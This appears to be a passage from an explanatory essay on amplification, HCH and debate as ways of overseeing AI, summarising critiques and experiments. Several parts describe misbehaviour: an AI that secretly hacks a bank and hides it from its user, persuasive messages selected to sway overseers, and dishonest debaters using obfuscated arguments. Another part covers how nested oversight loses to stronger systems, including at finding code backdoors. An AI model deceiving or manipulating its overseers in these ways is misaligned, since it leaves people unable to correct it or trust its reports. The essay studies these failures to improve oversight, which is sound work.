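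Wei Dai, who had proposed the translation example, argued that corrigibility might be lost in the same way. To help someone while leaving them in control, Hugh has to understand the person, work out what they meant, and weigh the request against their other wishes. Much of the knowledge this takes is as hard for Hugh to explain as the translator's. Copies of him that saw only fragments would probably take requests too literally and misread them without noticing.

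Dai doubted that learning from outside sources would solve the problem. If the system consults outside people in long conversations, it may manipulate them and learn from their corrupted answers. If it asks them only tiny questions, it loses the same understanding it lost by dividing Hugh's work.

Christiano replied by separating corrigibility from competence. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, probably easy to avoid and not severe enough to take the system out of the basin of attraction. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. This distinction reduces how much understanding has to be preserved when tasks are split among copies. But the copies still have to recognize when a step amounts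 to hiding something from the user, which takes some of the understanding Dai expected them to lose.

### Whether people can divide hard problems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a more practical objection in a 2022 post that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. In his experience, most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordinating people is difficult.

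Wentworth pointed to an experiment by Ought, a research non-profit that studied how people could divide up thinking. Participants took turns at a programming puzzle, each working for a few minutes before passing a shared document to the next person. According to one participant, people spent most of their time trying to understand the notes and often repeated earlier work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle alone.

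Rohin Shah had predicted something close to this before anyone played. He guessed that one hard puzzle would take more than 250 hours with this method, or 1,500 people working ten minutes each, and suspected that the group would never solve it. For a puzzle that normally took 45 minutes, he thought the fifth person might work out the answer. He would have been more optimistic if each person had been given half an hour. The trial is evidence that explaining a problem can take longer than solving it. It provides little evidence about inherited error, since the groups mostly failed to get far enough to inherit anything.

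Wentworth also described how a tree of well-meaning people could corrupt itself. Somebody far down ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it up. In a very large tree, there would be many such messages, and the ones people found hardest to ignore would reach the top. Even if everyone in the tree were honest, the top-level Hugh would receive a message selected for its effect on people like him.

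Shah thought the comparison with human organizations was too pessimistic because copies of one agent trained to do a task have no departmental rivalries. Developers can also work out an elaborate system of cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. If each agent asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of training approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies no human organization has tried. Wentworth thought the point about designing cooperation in advance had some merit but saw no reason to expect bureaucracies to improve with size.

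Wei Dai argued on Shah's side here, although he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organizations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies would not have. But a commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where people who trusted each other still spent hours every week negotiating what each could safely do. They solved the problem by charging everyone a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They needed the price because none of them could easily tell how much a restriction burdened the others.

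Wentworth accepted that people divide some work very successfully, such as on production lines, but pointed out that an alignment plan based on splitting problems has to split nearly all of them, and that a single important sub-problem that can't be split could spoil the result. The 2018 experiment with five mathematical puzzles does not refute his point, because its designers chose puzzles that divide exactly.

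### Learning that takes years

Byrnes rejects amplification on other grounds. He thinks the resulting systems would be too weak to be much of a danger or much of a defence against more powerful AI. He gave part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026).

When people spend years in a new field, they acquire new ways of thinking as well as new facts. A language model acquires its understanding when training changes its weights, which developers then usually freeze. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of introductory category theory. He doubts that it can imitate how that person learns well enough to spend years building a field absent from its training data. With its weights frozen, the model would have to reproduce in its temporary activity what another learning system does by changing its weights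 over millions of steps.

He proposes a thought experiment, which nobody has tried in practice, where developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. It would have to make sense of eigenvectors before it had any settled understanding of matrices, and it would face the same difficulty each time it produced another word.

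One commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations and build on them later, and that training might teach it to write the notes most useful to it. Byrnes answered that the notes would only be a longer textbook. The exchange is directly relevant to HCH, whose members live briefly and leave only messages for each other.

Byrnes's argument applies less clearly to the full training loop, because every round of distillation changes the weights. He accepts that a system which repeatedly gathered data and retrained itself might learn continually, and he excludes such systems from his argument. The loop would still need each group of frozen copies to produce something new enough to be worth training on. A commenter on *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* thought the argument might rule out things models can already do, since GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open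 mathematical problem. But developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show what imitation alone could achieve.

### Tests of weak judges

Researchers could test directly whether amplification passes on human error by giving a judge a known blind spot, amplifying that judge, and checking whether the final model has the same blind spot. The best-known experiments on debate instead test whether a weak judge can reach the right answer with help.

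In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and using the one that a model rated most convincing.

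Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, using weaker models instead of humans as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge saw everything but was less capable than the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with a judge working alone. Debate did beat having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong.

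These results suggest that debate is better at supplying a missing fact than at making up for weak reasoning. They do not show what happens when the judge and both debaters share a mistaken belief, because the researchers already knew the right answers and assigned a debater to defend them.

In 2023, an OpenAI team came closer to testing whether models inherit their teachers' errors by training strong models on the imperfect labels of weaker ones. The strong models outperformed their teachers, so they had not copied every error. When training also encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, even with a teacher roughly as capable as GPT-2. It still did worse than it could with correct labels. The experiment used models rather than people as teachers and involved no amplification.

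Dividing an argument into steps also gives debate a weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the flaw. If the judge examines one step at random, that step will look sound 99 times out of 100.

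Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover must then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. An honest estimator can therefore give every step the same modest doubt without having to find the flaw. Under certain conditions, including that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. This is a mathematical result about honest and dishonest debaters, so it isn't evidence of how often human judges make the same mistakes.

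Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a contest and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker. They fitted curves to the results of four games between language models and used them to estimate how well nested oversight would work, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

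| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fell further for stronger systems. They depend on these games and on the fitted curves, and another method of oversight might do better than any of the four. They also cover only failures caused by a difference in ability. An overseer and an agent trained on its judgments could be equally capable and still overlook the same backdoor.
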